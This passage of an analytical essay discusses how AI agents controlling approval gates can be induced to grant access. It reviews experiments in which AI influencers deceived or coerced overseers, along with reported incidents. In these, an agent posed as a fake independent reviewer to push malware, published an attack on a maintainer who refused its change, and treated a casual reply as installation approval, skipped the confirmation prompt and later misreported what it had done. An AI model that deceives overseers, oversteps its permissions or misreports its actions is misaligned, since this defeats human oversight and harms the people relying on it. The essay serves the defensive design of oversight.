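In the warehouse example, a diagnostician with no stake in the repair would have no reason to choose a test with false alarms. With an accurate test, the agent would invite the controller 30 times instead of 60 and keep the whole gain of 30. The agent can easily enforce this separation with capabilities, by giving the diagnostician a token that only permits reading the router's settings and waiting until after the diagnosis to give the controller a token that permits changing them.

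Separating diagnosis from repair has drawbacks when the two overlap. A mechanic who has opened a gearbox to find the fault might as well fix it, because a second mechanic would have to open it again. Dulleck and colleagues mention research on coronary artery disease in which combining diagnosis and treatment raised costs but, under some conditions, improved patients' health. Similarly, a network fault that spreads within minutes might do more harm during a separate diagnosis than an unneeded session would.

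The diagnostician's information also has to be independent of the controller. If the diagnostician relies on the controller's measurements of the regional line, the controller can determine its findings without communicating with it. The diagnostician needs its own meter and has to test the router directly. Even then, it will approve the repair if a staged crisis has really damaged the router's settings, because its job is only to find out whether a repair is needed. To catch this, it would also have to report the cause of the fault, which usually requires the regional network's records.

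### Second opinions

A second opinion can help even when both advisers sell repairs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a market, based on a 1993 model by Asher Wolinsky, in which some mechanics make money only on minor repairs and customers visit them first. These mechanics have no reason to exaggerate, because a customer who hears that the problem is serious goes elsewhere. Liability keeps them from calling a serious problem minor, because they would then have to fix it. The arrangement is worthwhile only if a diagnosis is cheap compared with the difference in cost between the two repairs.

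A warehouse could copy this by having its agent first consult a local maintenance program that can restart equipment but cannot access the router's settings. The agent would ask the controller for help only if the program reported that a restart had failed. This protects against the one-sided argument that left out the restart. It takes a few extra minutes but doesn't require the agent to judge the controller's motives.

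The controller can adjust more easily to other kinds of second opinion. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the judge would gain from even a little more information after the prosecutor's report, because she is exactly undecided. Suppose the warehouse agent has a check that exposes half of the unneeded repairs and never objects to a needed one. Among the 60 "needed" reports, it exposes 15 of the 30 false ones. The agent then invites the controller 45 times and gains 15.

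A controller that knows about the check can respond by loosening its own test, reporting "needed" for 60 of the 70 faults that a restart would clear. The check exposes 30 of these, so the agent is back to 60 invitations, half of them unneeded, and gains nothing. With a check that exposes nine in ten unneeded repairs, the agent still gains 23 even if the controller reports "needed" every time, because it issues only 37 invitations, 30 of them needed. The agent should therefore choose a second adviser accurate enough to rely on alone, or keep its checks secret from the controller.

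Accuracy in trials is not enough if the controller shapes what the second adviser sees. An adviser that applies the same test to the same readings will always agree with the controller, and the agent may treat the two reports as independent and become more confident without reason. Several approvers voting on one set of facts would create the same false confidence. Two advisers built on the same commercial model may also share blind spots that the controller can find by rehearsing with a copy of that model. A second adviser would be much more useful if it had its own sensors, used a different model and had no contact with the controller.

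### Liability for unneeded interventions

Liability was the most effective rule in the laboratory, but it covered only treatments that failed, as does Dulleck and Kerschbamer's liability condition. A controller whose sessions always get the scanners working would never breach either rule, however many of the sessions were unnecessary. A request gate needs a penalty for interventions that the agent didn't need, and somebody has to establish afterwards that they weren't needed.

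Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the familiar advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The warehouse equivalent is a copy of the router's settings and fault records, which the gate makes just before the controller enters. An independent technician could load the copy onto a spare router and see whether a restart fixes the fault. The old part is useful only if the owner can tell that it came from the right car and was worn out, and the copy is similarly useful only if the controller could not have altered it.

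A penalty smaller than the controller's gain from a session can increase the number of unneeded sessions. In the example of the 100 faults, suppose each session is worth 1 to the controller and it must pay the warehouse 0.8 for each unneeded one. The agent now loses only 0.2 on an unneeded session and gains 1 on a needed one, so it is willing to invite the controller whenever the need is at least 17% likely. Since the need is already 30% likely, the agent invites the controller all 100 times without any test. The warehouse is better off by 16 than if it had refused every time, but the number of unneeded sessions has risen from 30 to 70.

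Compensating the warehouse this way protects its finances but makes its agent careless about the boundary. As with staged crises, the expected penalty has to exceed the controller's gain, which may have little to do with the harm to the warehouse. Paying the penalty to someone other than the warehouse would keep the agent careful.

In the experiment, the software removed the option of inadequate treatment, so no seller could break or dispute the rule. Real liability rules constrain sellers less reliably. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention that a repaired machine may fail later for unrelated reasons, that a court can hardly verify a patient's claim to be in pain, and that American health maintenance organizations sought, and sometimes obtained, relief from liability through the government.

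An AI controller also has no money or professional licence to lose. Its operator can pay damages, which gives the operator a reason to retrain or restrict it, but this changes the controller's behaviour only if the operator notices the unneeded sessions and knows how to train the controller to stop causing them. The operator could instead subtract the penalty from the controller's reward, but that works only if the controller still responds to that reward once it is in use. Replacing the controller is the heaviest sanction, and the hardest to carry out when forty-one sites need it to allocate their bandwidth every day.

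## Experiments in which AI agents influence other agents' decisions

The buyers and sellers in the credence-goods experiment were people, but the inviting agent at a request gate may be an AI system. Researchers can directly test how easily another AI system can change such an agent's decisions. In the most relevant test, Smith and colleagues told AI agents to get a favorable decision from another agent by persuasion, deception or coercion. Deception worked best, and coercion had much weaker effects.

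### The five scenarios

In three of the scenarios, an overseer reviews a proposal from another agent, the influencer, and approves or rejects it under a written policy. Every proposal has a documented flaw, so the overseer should reject it.

- Privacy review: the influencer wants approval for a new software feature at a fictional consulting firm. One version scores employees on their Slack activity for use in performance reviews, without the impact assessment that European data protection law requires.
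- Code review: the influencer submits a program with a hidden defect, such as login tokens that an attacker could partly predict. The overseer can run a test that exposes the defect.
- Methodology review: the influencer submits a scientific report on impulsiveness in dogs. The report leaves out an analysis that the research plan promised and states that nothing departed from the plan.

In the other two scenarios, neither agent has authority over the other.

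- Scheduling: two assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. Each employer's favourite time clashes with the other's commitments, but exactly one slot suits both.
- Research: two AI researchers share a forum for their findings. The influencer has a secret goal of drawing its colleague away from the colleague's assigned line of research.

In the baseline reviews, the influencer presented its proposal and accepted the overseer's decision. In the other reviews, its instructions named one of the three kinds of influence. For coercion, it also received tools that could harm the overseer or a named employee, for example by filing a report about a slow review. Each review lasted at most eight messages, four from each agent.

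Six language models played the influencer and three played the other agent, which makes 18 pairs. In the first four scenarios, Smith and colleagues aimed to run each pair 100 times in each condition on every version of the task, and collected over 52,000 usable transcripts. The research scenario used a partly different set of models and tested only persuasion, with a target of 51 baseline runs and 102 persuasion runs per pair.

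### Approval in the reviews

Overseers approved about 8% of the flawed proposals in the baseline runs. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added, averaged over the pairs of models.

| Review | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | +16.2 | +36.9 | −0.7 (no detectable effect) |
| Code | +27.4 | +31.4 | +13.9 |
| Methodology | +10.4 | +13.6 | +8.6 |
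| All three | +18.9 | +31.2 | +5.7 |

Overseers facing an influencer instructed to deceive therefore approved roughly 39% of the proposals they should have rejected. The code review result is especially discouraging because a test that proved the defect was available throughout. A reliable test doesn't protect an overseer that fails to run it or discounts the result.

These averages include runs in which the influencer declined to follow its instructions. When Smith and colleagues kept only the runs in which it followed them without doing anything forbidden, the rises were 35.5 points for deception, 17.7 for persuasion and 15.0 for coercion. The coercion figure changed most, largely because the influencer Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the coercion task in 95% of its runs. The filtered figures are weaker causal estimates, since the runs that were kept may differ from the others in ways besides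 whether the influencer complied.

The three kinds of influence also overlapped. The persuasion instructions forbade invented facts, but 57% of persuasion runs contained a false claim, versus 3.5% of baseline runs. Excluding those runs hardly changes the effect of persuasion, so argument without detectable lies was enough to win approvals that the policy ruled out. This result is the closest in the reviews to the network controller's one-sided case for a router repair, in which every statement was true.

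Overseers usually recognized threats. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had not affected their assessment. Smith and colleagues conclude that overseers' resistance to open pressure gives little assurance that they will resist deception.

### Scheduling and research

In the scheduling scenario, refusal could leave both sides without a meeting. The table shows how the negotiations ended.

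| Condition | Influencer's favourite time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 0% |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deception | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Almost all baseline negotiations ended with a meeting time that suited both employers. Smith and colleagues scored each result from the influencer's side, with 1 for its favourite time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad time or no meeting. Deception raised the average score by 0.29, while persuasion left it almost unchanged because failed negotiations offset the gains from successful ones. A configuration mistake stopped the coercion runs after 8 messages instead of 12, so some that ended without a meeting might have reached one if they had continued.

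Most of the failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the other agent. Under persuasion, it offered a compromise in 94% of runs, but the influencer often insisted on its preferred time, and 62% of the runs ended without a meeting. The warehouse agent could similarly offer the network controller a narrower capability, such as permission to read the router's settings but not change them. An honest controller could often make use of that. If a controller rejects every offer short of full access, the agent has a reason to be suspicious, although some repairs do need full access.

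In the research scenario, persuasion raised the share of colleagues who changed direction by 21.4 percentage points. The influencer could reach its colleague only by posting findings on the forum, where fabrication was rare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest effect, raising the share of its own copies that changed direction by more than 62 points over the baseline runs. Of the 23 pairs with a result, 12 showed a clear increase and none a clear decrease. Another language model judged whether a researcher had changed direction, so these figures are less reliable than the approval rates, which Smith and colleagues took directly from the overseers' recorded decisions.

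Longer contact also seemed to help the influencer. In a small pilot with one pair of models, where the influencer also received coaching on persuasion, 3 of 15 colleagues changed direction over 8 working sessions. Over 16 sessions, 64% of 207 did. A network controller would be in contact with the warehouse agent for months, and a monitor that read one conversation at a time could miss influence that built up slowly.

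### Differences between models

An agent's resistance to deception in one task was a poor predictor of its resistance in another. When Gemini 3.1 Pro used deception in the privacy review, approval rose by 87.5 points with Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, as the overseer and by 79 points with GPT-5.4 Mini, but fell by 7.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the other influencers found Sonnet about as hard to deceive in that review. But in the code review, deception by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 raised Sonnet's approval rate by between 60 and 69 points. These figures cover only runs in which the influencer made a false claim and later admitted it.

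A warehouse operator can't use a general score for resistance to manipulation to choose the agent that will decide when to invite the controller to intervene. The operator would have to test each candidate on faults like those at the warehouse and against the model that runs the controller. Even a good result might not hold after an update to either model.

The models varied even more in their willingness to coerce. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly all of their coercion runs in the reviews, whereas the two Claude models almost never did. Yet threats brought no obvious advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 won approval in 18% of its coercion runs, the same share as Kimi K2.6, and Gemini and Grok did worse. Almost every approval that followed a threat came either after the influencer had also argued its case or in the overseer's first reply, so it is hard to attribute these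 approvals to the threats.

### How much carries over to a request gate

The models were instructed to influence others, and they may also have behaved differently because they were in a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or might behave worse because its actions have no real consequences.

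The comparison with the baseline is also uneven. A baseline run ended at the overseer's first decision, but an influencer told to persuade, deceive or coerce could keep trying after a rejection. Some of the extra approvals may come from giving the overseer more chances to approve. In the deception condition, the approval rate was 18 points higher than in comparable baseline runs even when the influencer made no detectable false claim. If all of that excess came from something other than lying, Smith and colleagues estimate, a false claim would still raise approval by about 36 points, far more than the 6 or so points from a threat. A controller at a real approval gate could also ask again after a refusal, so the effect of persistence is part of the danger designers face.

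In the reviews, the influencer was a subordinate facing an overseer that could usually check the facts. This is the biggest difference from a request gate, where the warehouse agent often can't check what the controller tells it and has no document showing which repairs are unnecessary. Deception might therefore work better at a request gate than it did in the reviews, although nobody has measured this.

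The weak results for coercion are even less reassuring. An early version of the privacy review let the influencer withdraw the overseer's tools or limit how often it could use them, much like throttling a warehouse's line. Practitioners told Smith and colleagues that this was unrealistic because companies keep such permissions separate, so the researchers replaced it with reports, deadlines and appeals to managers. The change was sensible for a study of office procedures, but it removed the power that a network controller has. The influencer also couldn't cause a fault and then offer to repair it in any scenario, so the study doesn't test staged crises.

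Smith and colleagues call for work on defences but compare none in their main experiments. The overseer's policy in the code review came closest to a defence. It stated that urgency, business pressure and organizational consequences were irrelevant to how serious a defect was. Coercion still had its largest effect on approval in that review. The rule may have helped, since the three reviews differ in many other ways, but it was not enough to prevent this effect.

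### Influence that nobody asked for

Training can teach a model to manipulate people even when its developers don't intend it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards. The model was repeatedly trained on conversations that simulated users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A controller could learn to deceive sites in the same way if its operator trains it on whether they accept its offers of help, since the sites can't see the regional network.

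The model also learned whom to manipulate. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harm in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. An auditor who read 40 conversations at random would have a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Similarly, a controller that had learned to treat the most trusting of forty-one sites differently would look honest in nearly all its dealings.

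Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety training into the process did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model began to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

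The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where bad conduct earned the highest ratings. The results show what training can produce under those incentives, but not how common the incentives are.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, instructed to remain truthful, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Dishonest or harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where the rate of disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, it fell. In sales, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. This change is small for any one customer, but a controller that sends thousands of messages could induce many requests at such a rate.

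The sales training made one model more persuasive to human participants, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained version's in 56% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou's results therefore suggest that an operator could make a controller more successful with its customers and, without noticing, slightly more deceptive.

Competition alone may be enough to produce deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against each other and revised their strategies drifted from honest strategies towards deceptive ones without being told to. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents played a game about using shared resources in which they could announce their intentions. The announcements helped the group coordinate, but some agents also used them to lie. They almost never resorted to backstabbing, which the researchers considered the worst form of lying. Both studies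 used simplified text-based worlds, and a controller with a monopoly would not face the competition that agents faced in the bidding study.

Deception also appears without competition or special training. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave tasks to agents built on 11 popular models and put obstacles in their way, such as unavailable information. The agents typically concealed the failure by guessing a result or fabricating a file, and telling them not to reduced this only slightly. They had no plan to gain access to anything, but an unplanned false report can still induce a request. If the network controller's diagnostic tool failed and the controller invented a finding of corrupted traffic, the warehouse agent would have the same reason to let the controller in as if the deception had been planned.

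### Requiring several agents to approve

A designer might respond to all this by having five agents consider each request and opening the gate only if three approve. The benefit depends on how easily the controller sways each one. If it sways each agent independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least three approve is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

At *p* = 0.3, the terms are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so the gate opens 16% of the time. The table compares this rate with the rates under other rules.

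| Chance of swaying each agent | One approver | Three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 17% |

Majority voting makes the gate safer only when the controller would win a single agent's approval less than half the time. At higher approval rates, it makes the gate less safe. Both situations occurred in the experiments by Smith and colleagues. At the average approval rate of about 39% under deception, at least three of five independent overseers would have approved 30% of the time. In the privacy review, a majority of five copies of Gemma 4 facing Gemini's deception would have approved at least 98% of the time, even if their decisions had been independent.

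Requiring all five agents to approve is much stricter, but it also blocks some wanted repairs. If each agent accepts a genuine need for help 90% of the time, at least three of five will accept it 99% of the time, but all five will only 59% of the time. The majority rule is also weaker when the controller can try repeatedly. With a 16% chance of success per attempt, a controller has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts.

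These figures hold only if the agents decide independently, and a staged crisis removes that independence. If the controller halves the warehouse's bandwidth, all five agents see the same failing scanners and have the same good reason to ask for help. If the outage convinces all of them 90% of the time and none of them otherwise, the gate opens 90% of the time whether the rule requires one approval, three or five.

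Even occasional common causes can make the gate open much more often. Suppose one attempt in five uses a false reading that convinces every agent, and the remaining attempts sway each agent independently with probability 0.3. The three-of-five gate then opens in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.163 = 33% of attempts, about twice as often as when every attempt sways the agents independently. Under the unanimous rule, the rate rises from 0.2% to about 20%.

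AI agents tend to make the same mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. A common formula for the effective number of votes among *n* judges is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. When *ρ* is about 0.44, nine judges count as two effective votes and five approvers count as 1.8.

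Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not be used to identify which one.

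Choosing better models as approvers may not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models that shared a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grew more alike as capability increased, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. Both studies measured accidental errors. The approvers' mistakes could be even more alike if a controller rehearsed its arguments against copies of them.

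Mixing models can still help if the voting rule uses their differences. Suppose the three overseers in the privacy review had voted as a panel while Gemini tried to deceive them. Assuming independent votes, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Mini would both have approved at least 69% of the time, enough for a majority even if Sonnet refused. A unanimous rule would have prevented almost all approvals. But the designer would have to know beforehand that at least one member was hard to deceive on that kind of task. In the code review, deception by Claude Opus 4.6 raised approval by at least 28 points with all three overseers.

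To guard against a staged crisis, one approver could receive the warehouse's bandwidth history from an independent meter and veto any request that followed an unexplained cut. The veto would block the request even if the other four approvers were all wrong about the cause of the outage, but it would also delay repairs after genuine congestion.

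## What deployed AI systems have done to obtain permission

The models in the experiments by Smith and colleagues had instructions to influence an overseer. In 2026, agents with no known instructions to do this also tried to get permission from people who could refuse it. Two of these cases concern open-source software, which has something close to a request gate. Anyone can propose a change to a project's code, but it takes effect only if a maintainer, often a volunteer, accepts it. The maintainer is roughly like the inviting agent, but doesn't depend on whoever proposes the change.

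### Invented reviewers

The more elaborate attempt happened during a July 2026 test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents cybersecurity challenges to solve. AISI let them use the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of its challenge.

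According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the agent presented its change as a fix for a crash and emailed both maintainers under invented names. When someone publicly warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it. It then posted a favourable review from a second account, and its reasoning shows it planned to wait a few minutes so the review would look independent. It used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also replaced the harmful code with a new version while claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake.

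A maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code had also opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concludes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

People could catch this attempt because the harmful part was in the proposal itself. In an induced router repair, it may not be. The fake review is a more direct warning about gates that require a second opinion, because one agent can run both accounts. Such a gate must establish that the second adviser is a separate party.

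AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor forbidden social engineering. AISI attributes the conduct mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its limits. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

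It is unclear whether the agent knew that it was deceiving real people. In the reasoning that iTnews quotes, it judged that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real. But it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. The case is therefore weaker evidence that the model would knowingly deceive a real maintainer, but a controller trained on simulated sites could make the same mistake.

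AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers don't measure how often agents try to obtain permission. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

### A public attack after a refusal

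In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent looked into his background and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent then linked to the post in a comment under the closed proposal, which Willison quotes, and told Shambaugh to "judge the code, not the coder".

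Like coercion, the attack penalized refusal, but it was poorly designed to change Shambaugh's decision. A threat works best while the target can still avoid the harm, and the post was already public. The agent doesn't appear to have offered to remove it in return for acceptance. The post might influence other maintainers more, since they now know that a refusal can lead to a public attack. A network controller could similarly punish one site in view of the other forty.

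Shambaugh didn't give in, and he called the attack "ineffectual" against him, though he thinks it would work today on the right person. It did persuade some bystanders. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's post instead of his account or the full discussion. He also reports that the maintainers later judged the improvement too fragile to be worth adding, so the agent would probably have failed even if it had persisted without attacking him.

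The agent apologized but went on proposing changes to other projects. Its anonymous operator later came forward and denied having ordered or reviewed the attack. The operator said that when the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually told it to respond by itself and not ask. The file that defined the agent's personality contained instructions not to stand down and not to let people bully it, but no instruction to attack anyone. Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. After he asked the operator to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive.

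### Taking "go on" as a yes

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that acted as though it had permission when neither maintainer had given it. The agent worked in a university research lab where six AI agents helped with daily operations. The head of the lab had the authority to decide what to install.

The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, first recommended the "immediate installation" of a software tool. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the lab's systems and objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it. The head of the lab agreed to wait. The second agent told the first to stand down, and the first acknowledged the message.

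Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked a routine question about the day's insights. The agent correctly identified a configuration problem in the lab's systems and presented the tool as the solution. The head of the lab replied "continué", his usual way of saying "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started installing it in the same turn.

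The installer prompted for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the prompt. This added 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 existing ones. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system blocked. Twelve minutes after the exchange began, the head of the lab noticed and told the agent to stop, and it did.

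A request gate would have prevented this installation, because the gate requires a signed capability and "continué" is not one. Cuadros and Maiga recommend a similar control, with separate authorization for each higher level of access. They also want software to enforce refusals as standing rules. The earlier refusal had been only a message, and the agent later said that the tool's benefits surely invalidated it.

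A gate wouldn't have stopped the agent from raising the matter again at a favourable moment. The head of the lab might have signed if the agent had asked just after describing a real problem. The gate could at least have shown him his earlier refusal and the reasons for it. The warehouse agent would need the same reminder, because the network controller could return to a rejected router repair whenever the scanners were working badly.

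The aftermath is a reason not to rely on an agent's own report of what it did. Without prompting, the agent described the episode as an installation that failed because a component was missing, but in a structured interview it described a breach of policy. The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide package about 18 hours later, but it missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which a fuller examination found days later.

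Cuadros built and ran the system and took part in the incident, so the paper relies mainly on logs for its factual claims. It can't establish that the forwarded thread caused the installation, because the agent already wanted the tool. The agent also had unrestricted access to the machine and conflicting instructions to ask first when uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". MJ Rathbun's personality file contained similar advice to be resourceful and ask only if stuck. Two cases can't show that such wording is dangerous, but an operator could easily include it in a network controller's instructions to encourage it to fix faults promptly.

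### When people put pressure on agents

An AI agent at a request gate may also have to resist pressure. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, lasting memory and command-line access to a computer. Each had an owner with authority over it, but other people could also write to it.

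The researchers got a lot from the agents by talking to them. Some agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information or accepted a false claim to be the owner. In one case, someone presented an agent with a conflict over keeping a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it took the drastic step of disabling its email program. It didn't properly check that the sensitive information was gone, and the step failed to achieve its purpose. A warehouse agent reacting to a perceived threat could make a similar mistake by granting the network controller far more access than the fault required.

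Other attempts failed, including a request to help forge an email, which agents refused, and an attempt at social engineering, which one agent rejected. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, which a single success can demonstrate, so the eleven main case studies provide little evidence of how often pressure succeeds. The people applying the pressure were also experts, and the agents had few restrictions on their tools.

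The successful impersonation shows that a gate's signature check is not enough. The warehouse agent also needs to verify who is talking to it. Otherwise, the controller could pose as the building's owner and order the agent to ask for help.

The agents could rewrite their own memory and operating instructions after a conversation, which creates a longer-lasting risk. Someone who persuaded such an agent to record a rule like "always accept router maintenance" would not need to persuade it again, and all its later requests would be genuine applications of that rule. The owner could prevent this by keeping the rules on intervention in a file that the agent can read but not change.

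### How often people hand over decisions

Many people ask an AI system to decide for them without being pressured to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk that a person would form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make or carry out decisions that depend on the person's values.

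Severe forms of each risk appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. False beliefs were the most common, at 0.076%. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. When the researchers also counted moderate cases, at least one risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development.

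The low rate for software is not good evidence that people think carefully before giving an AI system technical permissions. Sharma and colleagues first filtered out purely technical uses, then counted a delegated action only if it depended on the person's values. A site manager who approved every router session without reading the details would probably not appear in these figures.

In the conversations with moderate or severe risk, people usually asked the AI themselves what to do or write, accepted the answer and rarely objected. False beliefs most often came from the AI agreeing with what the person already thought, and the AI rarely invented them outright. An agent with the same habits could request intervention without any inducement. The controller would only have to answer "yes" when the agent asked whether it needed help.

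In 0.018% of conversations, the classifiers found signs that someone had handed a decision to the AI and later regretted it, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". This is probably an underestimate, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the AI. Most people who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so relying on complaints would miss many of the worst cases.

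Ratings are even less useful for finding such cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and some may like to defer. But an operator who treated a site's satisfaction as evidence that it made its requests freely could miss a problem. Training a controller on such ratings could make the problem worse, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

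More than 95% of the model's classifications fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a case that a human rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would still count towards that figure. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which also controls the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that usage studies published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. The company has let three outside institutions run studies on its data in a pilot programme.

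### Why successful attempts may be missing

An attempt to obtain permission is more likely to become public when it fails. Shambaugh knew he had refused and had a reason to write about what followed. If the other maintainer had believed the invented reviewer, the project's history might have shown only a routine approval. A request gate's log would likewise show only a routine approval after an induced request.

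A tactic can look much weaker than it is if people report its failures more often than its successes. Suppose agents try 100 times to induce someone to grant permission, and 30 attempts succeed. If people report half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, the public record will contain 35 failures and three successes, which gives an apparent success rate of about 8% instead of the true 30%. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

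In the known cases, the AI also lacked the controller's main advantages. None of the cases involved a controller that had to wait for a request, and matplotlib needed MJ Rathbun's code less than a warehouse needs bandwidth. Neither maintainer faced an outage that the agent had caused. Their refusals are therefore weak evidence of how a dependent agent would respond to a staged crisis.

The operator of a request gate could get better evidence by investigating a random sample of approved requests, including those that nobody complained about. If investigators checked 300 requests and found none that were induced, the true share would probably be below 1%, since a share of 1% would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes the investigators would recognize every induced request.

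## Payment fraud and waiting periods

Banks have a much fuller record of induced permission than AI developers do, because most victims eventually notice the missing money and ask for it back. In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal persuades a customer to send them money. The bank's authentication works correctly but doesn't stop the payment, because the customer logs in with the right password, confirms the right amount and wants the payment to go through.

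UK customers lost £316 million to APP fraud in 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026), which reports figures from the banks' trade association, UK Finance. Losses were 22% higher and cases 25% higher than in the first half of 2025. For all of 2025, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counted losses of £576.4 million in 248,070 cases. The report counts only attempts that cost someone money, so its figures can't show how often attempts succeed.

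### Payments that go where the customer intended

In some APP fraud, the customer means to pay a genuine party, such as a solicitor, but a criminal supplies different account details. UK Finance calls this malicious redirection. In malicious payee fraud, the money reaches the person the customer chose, but that person never delivers the goods or makes the investment.

Banks have better tools against redirection. They can compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if the two differ. Redirection accounted for just under a quarter of APP losses in 2025, down from over half in 2020. Losses to malicious payees rose by 35% in one year, to £437 million. Other causes may have contributed, but the pattern fits what one would expect at a request gate, where better authorization stops forged and altered requests but not induced ones.

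The number of payments in each case gives some idea of how long a false belief can last. This table uses UK Finance's figures for three kinds of malicious payee fraud in 2025.

| Type | What the victim believes | Payments per case | Average loss per case | Share of losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The goods will arrive | 1.5 | £671 | 78% |
| Investment | The money is in a real fund | 3.8 | about £14,900 | 48% |
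| Romance | The relationship is real | 9.7 | about £6,200 | 67% |

A romance fraud victim who makes ten payments has usually had time to reconsider after most of them, but the criminal has also had time to keep talking to the victim. Criminals often ask for small sums first to build trust.

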